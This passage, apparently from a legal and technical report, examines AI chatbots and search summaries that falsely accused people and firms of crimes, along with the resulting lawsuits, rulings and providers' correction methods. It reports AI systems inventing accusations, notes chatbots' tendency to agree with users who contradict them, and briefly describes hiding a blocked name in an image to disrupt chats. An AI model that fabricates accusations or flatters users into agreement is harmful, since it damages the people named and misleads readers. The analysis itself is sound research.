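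The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh's blog, explains that large companies usually prefer federal courts, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. The ruling therefore helps Wolf River. But the judge decided only that the letter stated its figure clearly, not that the figure was right. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a guide from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 for people whom AI systems falsely accuse of crimes, had found no report of a state court ruling on the merits by 15 November 2026.

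### MacIsaac's cancelled concert

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, confronted Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, with an AI Overview about him in December 2025 and cancelled one of his concerts. The overview contained false claims that he had convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologized publicly.

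The registry claim was harder to check than the claim about Wolf River, because only the police can access that registry in Canada. The concert organizers could have searched court records for the alleged convictions, but only if they knew where to look. They had a community event to protect, which gave them good reason to cancel before checking. They told MacIsaac why they cancelled. If they had quietly booked another musician, he might never have known that he had lost anything.

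In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google knew or should have known that AI Overviews could be wrong, and that it should be no less liable for its software than for a human spokesperson. He also complained that Google had not contacted him or offered an apology or retraction.

Google did not comment on the lawsuit. Its spokeswoman Wendy Manton had said in December that AI Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing", and that when they misinterpret web content, Google uses those cases to improve its systems. The false statement disappeared. MacIsaac knew when it had appeared and who had read it only because the First Nation had brought the AI Overview to him.

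Under Canadian law, Google would have had to prove the statement true, and MacIsaac would not have had to prove fault or financial loss. One cancelled concert can hardly account for $1.5 million, but it would have been good evidence that someone had read the accusation and believed it.

MacIsaac filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). No court will now decide the claim. A plaintiff may discontinue after a settlement or because he has given up, so the notice is not evidence of how strong MacIsaac's case was.

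### Battle v. Microsoft

In an earlier dispute, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in federal court in Maryland in July 2023. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the search engine Bing, which used ChatGPT, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. It stated that Battle had been sentenced to eighteen years in prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

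The two first names differ only in the order of two letters, which a reader could easily take for a typing error. The conviction was also real, so a landlord or client who looked it up would have found court records that seemed to confirm the accusation. Checking would have exposed the errors about Wolf River and MacIsaac, but here the reader would have had to compare ages, photographs or careers to see that there were two men.

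At Microsoft's request, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. As of October 2025, the public docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished. Companies usually put arbitration clauses in a product's terms of use, so a subject who accepts such terms to find out what a chatbot tells people about him may lose the chance to bring his complaint before a public court.

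### Customers who leave without a word

Wolf River's sales staff could count contracts and phone former customers, but they could not count the homeowners who searched for the company, read about the lawsuit and called another installer without ever contacting Wolf River. Every loss in the complaint concerns someone who had already signed a contract or at least received a proposal. They may be a minority of the customers the company lost, since people tend to look up a contractor before inviting one to their home.

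A business with many customers still has a much better chance of discovering an error than a private person does. Suppose that each person who turns away because of a false statement has probability p of telling the subject why, independently of the others. If n people turn away, the probability that at least one of them speaks up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a company that loses 50 customers has a 92% chance of hearing the reason at least once. If three landlords reject Dana, she has about a 14% chance. Wolf River's staff also asked departing customers directly, which raises p. Dana could ask too, but a landlord who believes she is a convicted fraudster may well tell her the flat is taken to avoid an awkward conversation.

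The known cases are therefore a selected sample. They tend to involve subjects who deal with many people, or errors whose readers were willing to confront the subject. The Star reports that Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, for example, learned of an article on Microsoft's MSN portal because people asked him about it. An Indian news site had used a chatbot to write about a broadcaster facing trial for sexual misconduct, and had added Fanning's photograph, although nobody had charged him with anything. The accusations in such cases are also extreme. If a chatbot wrongly described Fanning as semi-retired, he might lose work for years without anyone thinking to mention the description to him.

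The cost of suing further reduces the number of known cases. Wolf River's own general counsel signed its complaint, while Hood dropped his claim because he could not afford to pursue it. Other disputes are settled or sent to arbitration, out of public view, before anyone tests the evidence.

The lawsuits probably miss most of the subjects who lost something, and they may also overstate what some plaintiffs lost. A subject who discovers an AI error during a bad year has an obvious explanation for lost sales, and a legal reason to prefer it to a weak market or poor reviews. The number of lawsuits and the sums they claim are therefore not a sound basis for estimating the total damage from such errors.

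### Proof of loss for a company and for a person

Futurism's *Pants on Fire* quotes Volokh as saying that Wolf River has "what a lot of people who've been libeled have a hard time proving". The company numbers its contracts and records their prices and why customers leave. Because it makes many similar sales, an expert can also estimate unexplained losses by comparing one year with another.

Dana has one application and one rejection. Even if she learned about the chatbot's answer, the landlord could say he preferred another tenant, and she would have no earlier year for comparison. The value of her loss is also unclear. It might be a month in a hotel, higher rent elsewhere, or a longer commute. Wolf River's four officers are in a similar position in their own lawsuit, because the cancelled contracts belonged to the company, not to them.

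American law already deals with part of this problem for ordinary background checks. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening agency's report must tell the applicant and name the agency. The applicant can then obtain the report and dispute it. Congress wrote these rules for agencies that compile reports on consumers, and they probably do not cover a landlord who asks a general chatbot. Without such a notice, Dana is unlikely to find out why the landlord turned her down.

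Defamation law makes up for some of the difference by presuming harm in certain cases, which may help Dana more than Wolf River. In *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff cannot recover presumed damages for a statement on a matter of public concern without proving actual malice. A state lawsuit over consumer fraud is probably a matter of public concern, but a tenant's made-up conviction, reported to a single landlord, may not be. Wolf River may therefore have to prove its millions in damages contract by contract or through statistics, while Dana could ask a jury to put a value on harm she cannot measure.

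## Two Munich publishers against Google: who must check a reported error

Two Munich publishers asked only for an order for Google to stop, so unlike Wolf River, they did not have to prove that Google was careless or how much business they had lost. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of their application for a preliminary injunction, a fast-track order based on provisional evidence (LG München I, 2026). The court held that the AI Overviews about the publishers were Google's own statements and threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

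The first plaintiff is a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

### An error that could survive a look at the source

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Screenshots that LG München I reproduced in its judgment show that the overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices and advised readers to be extremely careful. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and demanding money from people who had already paid. A search on 26 January returned a different text, which also began with "Yes" and added that the company sent bills for "Premium Gold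 packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" when someone typed the company's name, much as it had suggested "lawsuit" to Wolf River's customers.

The summaries had mixed up the publishers with two unrelated firms, one with a name very similar to Verlagshaus24. The accusation about phone calls came from an article in which a law firm warned about another business. Both summaries cited this article, although it mentioned neither publisher.

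A reader who opened the article should have noticed that. But the second summary described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as" the firm with the similar name, and according to the first, the company often changed its name to avoid being identified. Anyone who believed this would have taken a warning about the other firm as confirmation. The publishers knew at once that they had no connection with that firm. An outsider could have compared the companies' directors and owners in Germany's public company register, but that would not have ruled out an informal arrangement.

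### From the complaint to the judgment

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers demanded in a letter and an email that Google stop showing the text and promise to pay a penalty if it reappeared. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to a web form. They submitted the complaint again through the form. |
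| 10 February | A new search returned a summary that was similar in its main points. |
| 24 February | Google asked for more information. |
| Later, before the judgment | Searches returned different summaries, which warned readers not to confuse the company with the dubious firm. |
| 23 April | The court held a hearing. |
| 28 May | The court issued the injunction. |

Google took 22 days to ask its question, and the accusation was still appearing eight days after the complaint. The later warning against confusing the firms was a better correction than saying nothing, since it could also reach customers who had seen the old text. It still mentioned the publishers alongside a scam, though only people who had searched for one would see it. Google attributed the change to "machine learning", so it is unclear whether the complaint contributed.

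Google argued that the case was over because the old text no longer appeared. But German courts presume that someone who has violated a right may do so again, and the usual way to rebut this is to sign a promise not to repeat the violation, backed by a penalty. Google had not signed one. The court added that, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out the algorithms producing the old statements again. Martin Bernklau's experience with Copilot suggests that this rule is sensible for text generated afresh for each search.

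### Why the publishers could not use the GDPR

Google argued that the publishers could not claim erasure under Article 17 because the GDPR does not protect companies, and the court agreed. A freelancer who trades under her own name could still rely on the GDPR, as could a manager named in a summary.

The publishers relied instead on what German lawyers call the company personality right, which protects a company's standing as a business or an employer. The courts derive it from two constitutional provisions, one protecting the free development of personality and the other extending basic rights to companies where the nature of the right allows. Under the Civil Code, a company can demand that anyone who has violated this right stop, whether or not that person was at fault. Starbuck and Keene, by contrast, must prove actual malice.

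The personality right is narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because courts must weigh the harm to the subject against the speaker's freedom of expression. But a claim based on it can lead to a judgment much faster. The Munich publishers had theirs less than four months after their first letter, while Max Schrems's GDPR complaint was still pending after two and a half years. The publishers' injunction brought no compensation, and they would have to sue separately for lost sales.

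The EU's AI Act did not help them either. The court noted that the parts of the act then in force offered people only a way to complain to a market surveillance authority.

### Google's own words

Google argued that it was acting as a search engine that automatically displays other people's information, which would have brought it under a more lenient rule. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine must act against an unlawful page only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Its main reasons were that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine normally has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and so cannot investigate what they wrote.

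LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. A list of links already makes the web usable, so a summary above it may be convenient but is not necessary. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence for this. Google also did not need to contact any author, because its own system had produced the statement.

The wording of the summaries supported this view. Their answer to the question was "Yes", they arranged the accusations under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and they included advice for customers. Above all, they contained claims found on none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publishers and the other firms. The court reasoned that Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms.

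This last group of facts is the strongest part of the ruling. People can disagree about whether the paraphraser or the original author is responsible for a faithful paraphrase, but if a statement has no original author, only Google can be responsible. The court also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the law firm whose article Google had cited, because the article said nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that takes some effort to recognize.

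The court also distinguished this case from the 2013 autocomplete ruling, which required Google to act only once it knew of a violation. Autocomplete had suggested a possible question to the publishers' customers, while the AI Overview gave them an answer to it.

### The protection for hosts

The Munich court held that Google could not rely on the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act either. The act limits the liability of companies that transmit or store other people's information. Under Article 6, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content uploaded by a user as long as it does not know about the content, and acts quickly once it does. A forum that hosts a customer's false review can rely on this. By contrast, the court held that Google was doing more than storing somebody else's text when it displayed an AI Overview.

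The protection would not have ruled out an injunction, because Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a host to end or prevent a violation. But if the court had accepted that Google was only an intermediary, Google would have had a better argument that German law required it to act only on obvious violations.

The German law firm SKW Schwarz concludes that a provider whose AI output counts as its own statement is, in principle, liable as if it had written the text. Google would then be liable like a newspaper that prints an article under its own name.

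### Why the links did not help

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it through the links. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this does not normally free anyone from liability for what they have said. German courts had already applied the same principle to magazines, because some people read only the front page. If a headline there makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside corrects the impression.

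The AI Overview also made a complete statement, and the court found no indication in it that the content might be unreliable. Users could see that AI had produced the text, and they could open a box with further explanations from a three-dot menu, but neither amounted to a warning beside the accusation. The court also observed that Google's argument undermined its own product, since a summary is of little use if people have to read every linked page anyway.

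In Walters's case, OpenAI's warnings helped persuade the Georgia judge that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The Munich court found no such warning, so it did not have to decide what effect one would have had. Its remark about usefulness suggests that a general warning would not have protected Google, but another court could reasonably conclude that Google lost partly because the warning was missing.

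### Google could not know, but it could compare

German procedure allows a party to dispute a fact by saying it has no knowledge of it. Google used this rule to dispute the publishers' claim that they had nothing to do with the other firms. It argued that their complaint had therefore not shown an obvious violation, and that they had not explained why the remaining accusations were false.

This was a fair description of Google's position. Google had no records of who owned small publishing companies, just as the provider in the landlord's case has no records about Dana. Google could also have expected the same denial from a real scam business.

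The court answered that Google did not have to know, because it could compare its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. Google had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. The comparison would have shown that no linked page connected the publishers with the other firms.

The comparison could only have shown that the claim lacked support, not that it was false. But a company that has published an accusation and can find no basis for it has a good reason to withdraw it, even if it never learns the truth. The duty is therefore practical, because Google would only have to reread pages its system had already retrieved, not investigate the publishers' business.

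The check would also have exposed the false claims about Wolf River's lawsuit and Keene's life sentence. But the reviewer must not assume that the summary's claims are true. A reviewer who accepted that Verlagshaus24 was another name for the dubious firm would have found plenty of support for the summary in the law firm's article.

The method is less helpful when a source is itself wrong, because a faithful summary of a false newspaper report would pass. It also does not work when a chatbot answers from its weights alone, as ChatGPT presumably did about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because the provider has no sources to reread. A provider could stop repeating any accusation that has no source, but the Munich judgment does not go that far.

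The court also left open when the duty begins. It suggested that a check might be required only after someone has pointed out a possible violation, but it did not have to decide because Google had undisputedly received the complaint. The timing makes little difference to companies that monitor their own search results. Dana would benefit much more from a duty that applied without notice, since she may never learn of an error to report.

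### Who had to show that the claims were false

In an injunction case, each side only has to make its facts credible, and a sworn statement can be enough. The court then treats a claim as true or false for the purposes of the proceedings, without hearing the full evidence. It went through the accusations one by one:

| Claim about the publishers | What the court relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
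| They are connected with the two other firms | The publishers' sworn statement, to which Google had no substantial reply | Prohibited |
| They run scams or are known for dubious practices | An opinion, but based on the false connection | Prohibited |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | An opinion without a factual basis, since the reviews Google submitted did not describe unknowing subscriptions | Prohibited |
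| They bill people after phone calls that never took place (first publisher only) | The cited article concerned another business | Prohibited |
| They demand payment twice, change names to avoid being identified, fail to unlock digital content and cannot be reached | Google had to show that this was true and could not | Prohibited |
| They work with a certain debt collector | The publishers had to show that this was false and did not | Allowed |
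| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | The court did not find this statement in either summary | Allowed |

The burden of showing the truth fell on Google when a factual claim was likely to damage the publishers' reputation seriously. The courts take this rule from the criminal code, which punishes people who spread a damaging claim about someone unless they can prove it true. It resembles the Canadian rule that would have applied in Ashley MacIsaac's case. (EU law on removing search results places more of the burden on the subject.)

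Working with a debt collector is ordinary business, so the rule did not apply to that claim. The publishers' sworn statement didn't mention the collector, and they lost on this point. If the claim was false, adding a sentence to the statement to say so might have changed the result.

Under this rule, the provider would have to show that Dana was convicted of fraud, which it could not do. Dana would have to show with a birth certificate that the birth date given for her was wrong, but a German court might not consider a wrong date harmful enough to violate her personality right. She would do better to use the GDPR to correct the date.

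The court seems to have been wrong about the last claim in the table. It held that the statement appeared in neither summary and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. But the screenshot of the first summary ends with a warning that Verlagshaus24 is a known scheme that sells subscriptions and collects debts "auf unseriöse Weise" (in a dubious way). The publishers had copied almost exactly these words into their application. The error probably changed little in practice, because the injunction prohibits the broader accusation of dubious business practices.

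Google had a better case on the claims about customer service. It submitted reviews in which people complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unjustified reminders and unfriendly staff. The court replied that reviews by unknown users do not prove a claim, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. The court was right, but this meant that one sworn statement from the subject counted for more than a series of complaints from customers, whom Google could not easily bring to court. The judgment does not establish that those customers were wrong. A summary that said "some reviewers complain that they could not reach the company" and linked to their reviews would probably have been much easier to defend.

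### Four other courts

Vetrugno, an Italian auditor and teaching assistant in private law, sees the Munich ruling as part of a convergence among German courts (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The decisions have something in common, but they concern different kinds of law, and he leaves out the one that least fits this convergence.

In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, but thought a false AI Overview could unfairly obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that companies could use antitrust law against false AI texts. That might help a firm that loses visitors to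 a wrong summary, but the statement in this case was not about the surgeons themselves, and any competent colleague could have checked it.

The Hamburg order of 23 September 2025 is closer to the Munich case. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on X that taxpayers' money financed Campact, a German campaign organization that relies on donations. The court prohibited the statement based on Campact's personality right. The post appeared publicly under Grok's own account, so xAI could not present itself as a search engine listing other people's pages. Campact could also see exactly what others were reading, unlike the subject of a private chat.

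Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same product. A perfume distributor complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, named cheap imitations when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands. The court rejected its trademark and competition claims. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees the text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. In the court's view, the content depended only on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query.

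The rulings conflict much less than they first appear to, because the courts had to decide different questions. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and Google was not selling perfume. The distributor also did not base its case on false statements or on Google's failure to act after a notice. The AI texts summarized comparisons that existed on other websites.

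The two courts still disagree about how an ordinary user understands an AI Overview. The Munich judges have the better argument on invented claims, because the Berlin court assumed that the content depends only on third-party pages, which is wrong if no page contains the claim. For accurate summaries of other people's claims, the Berlin view is at least as plausible. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the two decisions as examples of an emerging debate, which seems more accurate than Vetrugno's claim of convergence.

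The most recent case is also the closest to Dana's. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of the Aachen Regional Court of 24 September 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told a doctor what AI Mode returned for the doctor's name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). According to the answer, he had been released from his duties, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not change this.

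The court followed the Munich ruling and prohibited the statements less than four weeks after the colleague's tip. The doctor had sworn that they were false, and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had involved someone else, an advantage few subjects will have.

The Aachen order suggests a doubtful way to check the error. The court wrote that Google could easily have confronted its own AI with the doctor's objections, because the AI would then have concluded that the statements were false. Perhaps it would have, but chatbots often agree with a user who contradicts them, so a doctor who really had been convicted might have obtained the same answer. Comparing the text with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is a much better test because the result does not depend on how firmly the subject objects.

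### Objections and the appeal

Google said on 12 June 2026 that it intended to appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It said that the great majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that it acts quickly when they violate its policies. A low overall error rate does little for the publishers, since a summary can still accuse them in every search for their name. Google's claim to act quickly is hard to reconcile with the timeline of their complaint.

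Google also said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* objects that the company did not explain how to distinguish the two. One could separate claims that a source contains from claims that no source contains, which is where the Munich judgment is strongest. But the court's reasoning about headings, wording and the opening "Yes" would apply to nearly every AI Overview, including accurate ones. On appeal, Google could accept responsibility for invented connections and still challenge this broader reasoning.

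A more serious objection is that people could lose warnings about real scams. A dishonest company could send Google the same letter as the publishers, with a false sworn statement. Google would then have to show that the damaging claims were true, and anonymous reviews would not be enough. Its safest response would be to show no summary for any search that combines a company's name with "scam". The threat of prosecution for a false sworn statement will deter some companies, and the links below the summary would remain. Still, the court weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's interests without separately considering the public's interest in such warnings.

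The court also gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they expressed nobody's conviction. The court could defensibly hold Google liable for the text as its own while giving it little protection as Google's speech, though this looks inconsistent. A manufacturer is responsible for what its machine does even though the machine has no views to protect. The argument would be weaker if Google had deliberately designed the system to warn consumers about bad businesses.

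The appeal appears to have still been pending in early December 2026. The Higher Regional Court in Munich would make the final decision in the injunction proceedings, so the publishers' case could reach the Federal Court of Justice only after a full trial. The federal court may consider a related duty sooner, because the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled on one under unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed a further appeal. That is apparently the case published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which concerned statements by a chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website. The company was answering for a chatbot that advertised its own services, so even a clear ruling might not settle what Google owes to a stranger accused in one of its summaries.

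## What a provider can change after a report

The Munich court expected Google to reread its sources after a complaint and withdraw any claim that none of them supported. Withdrawing a claim is harder for an AI system than for a newspaper, because the system writes a new answer to every question. Users discovered one of OpenAI's methods in late November 2024, when they noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". It deleted its unfinished answer, displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the error appeared even when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards.

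### The blocked names

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. At least three of these men had objected to something ChatGPT did. Hood is the Australian mayor who threatened to sue over an invented prison sentence. Ars Technica found the block on his name in mid-2023, a few months after his lawyers wrote to OpenAI. Turley, an American law professor, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a claim that he committed sexual harassment on a student trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the Washington Post article that ChatGPT cited did not exist. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Scorza, an Italian lawyer who then sat on the board of the Garante, had written about using a GDPR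 deletion request on ChatGPT.

Complaints don't fully explain which names ChatGPT wouldn't write. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI, yet ChatGPT wrote his name when Ars Technica tested it.

OpenAI gave two explanations, both quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). It first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it lifted the block on Mayer but kept the others. It did not say which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect. One candidate, whom OpenAI would not confirm, was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror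 watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, and the historian's family told the Times that banks had frozen his transactions as a result.

Turley never sued. He writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) that the block lasted more than a year and that OpenAI never contacted him about the accusation or the block. He objects that people should not have to choose between appearing as felons and not appearing at all. The block also did not cover other products. In 2023 the Washington Post had found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation. Ars Technica found that the blocks did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. A tenant-screening app built on the API could still have given a landlord a false answer about someone whose name was blocked.

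The blocks also affected people who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could end someone else's chat by hiding the name in faint type in an image. A website owner could similarly have put a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it. An unexplained error message can also hurt the subject's reputation, since a landlord who sees one after typing Dana's name may wonder what she has done.

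### How subjects ask for a correction

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* tells people, with or without an account, to use a form in its privacy portal by choosing "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". They must supply the details that appear in the answers, links to the chats, precise reasons for removal and proof of identity, such as a government-issued document. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers, for instance, whether the person has a public role and how old the information is.

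This procedure suits Max Schrems better than Dana, because his passport proves both his identity and his birth date. Dana has no link to the landlord's chat unless he sends her one, and she may not get the same answer in her own test. OpenAI states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and that clear evidence such as a court decision may count in favour of removal. No court has cleared Dana of fraud, because nobody charged her. The best evidence she could send is a clean extract from a criminal register, if her country issues one.

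In May 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published a report that describes what OpenAI does when someone says ChatGPT has given false information about them. OpenAI checks that the information relates to the person asking and tests whether the model produces it. If the information proves false, the company may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. One filter then looks for these details in users' questions and another in ChatGPT's answers.

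OpenAI will not correct or block information unless it can tie it to one particular person, which is often impossible when the name is common. A man whom ChatGPT confuses with a convicted criminal of the same name is therefore among the people least likely to get help. OpenAI gave the regulators no evidence of how many requests fail for this reason.

Anthropic asks for the prompt, a screenshot or description of the answer, and any web addresses in the answer. Dana could meet this request more easily, because a screenshot from the landlord would be enough. In its privacy policy, as reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in answers but says this may not always be possible.

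A 2024 version of Google's privacy page for its Gemini chatbot said that some laws may let people object to the use of their data or ask for corrections to false personal data in answers. The August 2026 version also describes how Google handles ordinary feedback. Human reviewers judge whether answers were inaccurate and suggest better ones, but they have no special knowledge of the person an answer describes. Microsoft's description of Copilot in Bing directed Europeans to the form Microsoft already used for requests to remove search results, and everyone else to a general form for reporting concerns.

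Published counts give little information about how such requests turn out. California requires companies that handle the data of at least ten million of its residents a year to publish figures on privacy requests. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2024. The company received 76,626 correction requests and denied 1,066, or 1.4%. It denied 1.7% of 751,976 deletion requests, and on average it responded to each kind in less than 72 hours.

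Most of these requests probably concerned users' own account details, such as an outdated email address. OpenAI cites failure to verify an account as an example of a reason for denying requests, and three days leave little time to weigh the public interest. The figures don't separate requests about account data from requests about ChatGPT's answers, so nobody outside the company can work out how often someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen succeeds.

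### Output filters

An output filter is the quickest remedy because it doesn't require changing the model. The simplest kind blocks any answer that contains a name on a list. It works whatever the model would have written about the person, and the provider can keep it when replacing the model. But it would miss an answer that identifies Hood only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire. It also can't protect anyone from a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, as Google's withdrawal of Gemma from its website showed.

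OpenAI has since developed a finer filter, which it told the Canadian regulators can block a single detail about a public figure and let ChatGPT give the rest. Schrems needed such a filter in 2024, when the company offered only to block his name. OpenAI generally treats people as public figures if they have a substantial online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. It is unclear whether a private person like Dana could have a single claim blocked or only her whole name.

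Blocking one claim requires more than matching words. A filter for the false claim that Dana was convicted of fraud would have to catch "she did time for fraud" but allow "a chatbot falsely accused her of fraud". Otherwise it would suppress the correction along with the error. Even if a provider blocks the wrong birth date of 14 March 1981, a model that is only guessing can produce another wrong date the next time. Blocking every birth date given for Dana would prevent this, but it would also suppress the right one.

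### Notes, web searches and corrected pages

A provider can also change what the model reads before it answers. When a question mentions Dana, the system could insert a hidden note saying that she was born on 2 November 1984. The model could then answer correctly and calculate that she is 42 in December 2026, whereas the false date would make her 45. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied facts that follow from an edited fact in 2023. They found that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods they tested for changing a model's weights.

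To use such notes, the provider would need to keep a file of verified facts about people, which it has so far avoided. A user might also get the model to reveal a note. A note denying that Dana was convicted of fraud could put "Dana" and "fraud" in the same answer, much as the disambiguating summary in Munich still mentioned the publishers alongside a scam. And if several people share her name, the system must determine which of them the landlord means.

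OpenAI now uses a related method that doesn't need a file of facts. After a correction request, it can make ChatGPT more likely to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned. The company says this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. Canada's federal regulator accepted that this measure, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, gives people an adequate way to have outputs corrected.

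That conclusion seems right for Hood, whose role as a whistleblower is well documented in the press. It is too generous for Dana, because a search may find nothing about her, or only a namesake. She could publish her date of birth on a website for ChatGPT to find, but then she would have to make private information public to correct the error. Searching can also expose more personal information. In the regulators' own tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more of it than GPT-3.5, which could not search.

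If the error comes from a web page, the subject can ask the publisher to correct the page, or a search company can remove it from its index. This fixes the answer for every system that rereads the page, but not for models that learned the old text in training. When the cited pages don't contain the false claim, as in James Keene's and Wolf River Electric's cases, Google can instead stop showing a summary for that search or compare the summary with its sources, as the Munich court proposed.

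### Training a model to decline

The remedies so far depend on somebody reporting an error. A provider can also protect people who never discover an error about themselves by training its model to say when it doesn't know. The usual method is to collect questions the model gets wrong, pair them with answers such as "I don't have reliable information about this person", and train the model further on these pairs.

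In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a group of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that made the model decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that switched this default off. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he was a chess player.

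The same research suggests that this training will protect people least when a model recognizes their name but has little information about them, because it may then answer when it should decline. Łukasz Olejnik was probably in this position, since ChatGPT gave him a false paper title close to his real field. A namesake of a famous person could have the same problem.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private information such as home addresses, even when it was available online. In the company's own evaluation, which it did not corroborate, GPT-3.5 withheld such information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time. OpenAI had no measure of whether the models would disclose opinions or rumours about people. If a 2% failure rate applied independently to each of 50 questions about Dana, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%.

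Declining too often keeps information from people who have good reasons to ask whether a contractor holds a licence or what a politician has said. A rule that covers only a narrow kind of fact blocks fewer of these questions. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI promised to test one such rule within six months. Its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' relatives who are minors, even when a current web page states them.

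### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing tries to replace the false fact inside the model. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they first recorded its internal activity on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They then scrambled the words "Space Needle" so that the model failed, and restored the recorded activity one piece at a time to see which piece brought back the answer "Seattle". Restoring activity in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, had a particularly strong effect.

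Each of those layers contains a matrix of weights, W, which ROME treats as a memory. A key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the name, and multiplying it by W gives a value, v, which represents information about the person. To correct Dana's birth date, the method computes the key k₀ for her name and searches for a value v₀ that makes the model answer "2 November 1984". It then replaces W with

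W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

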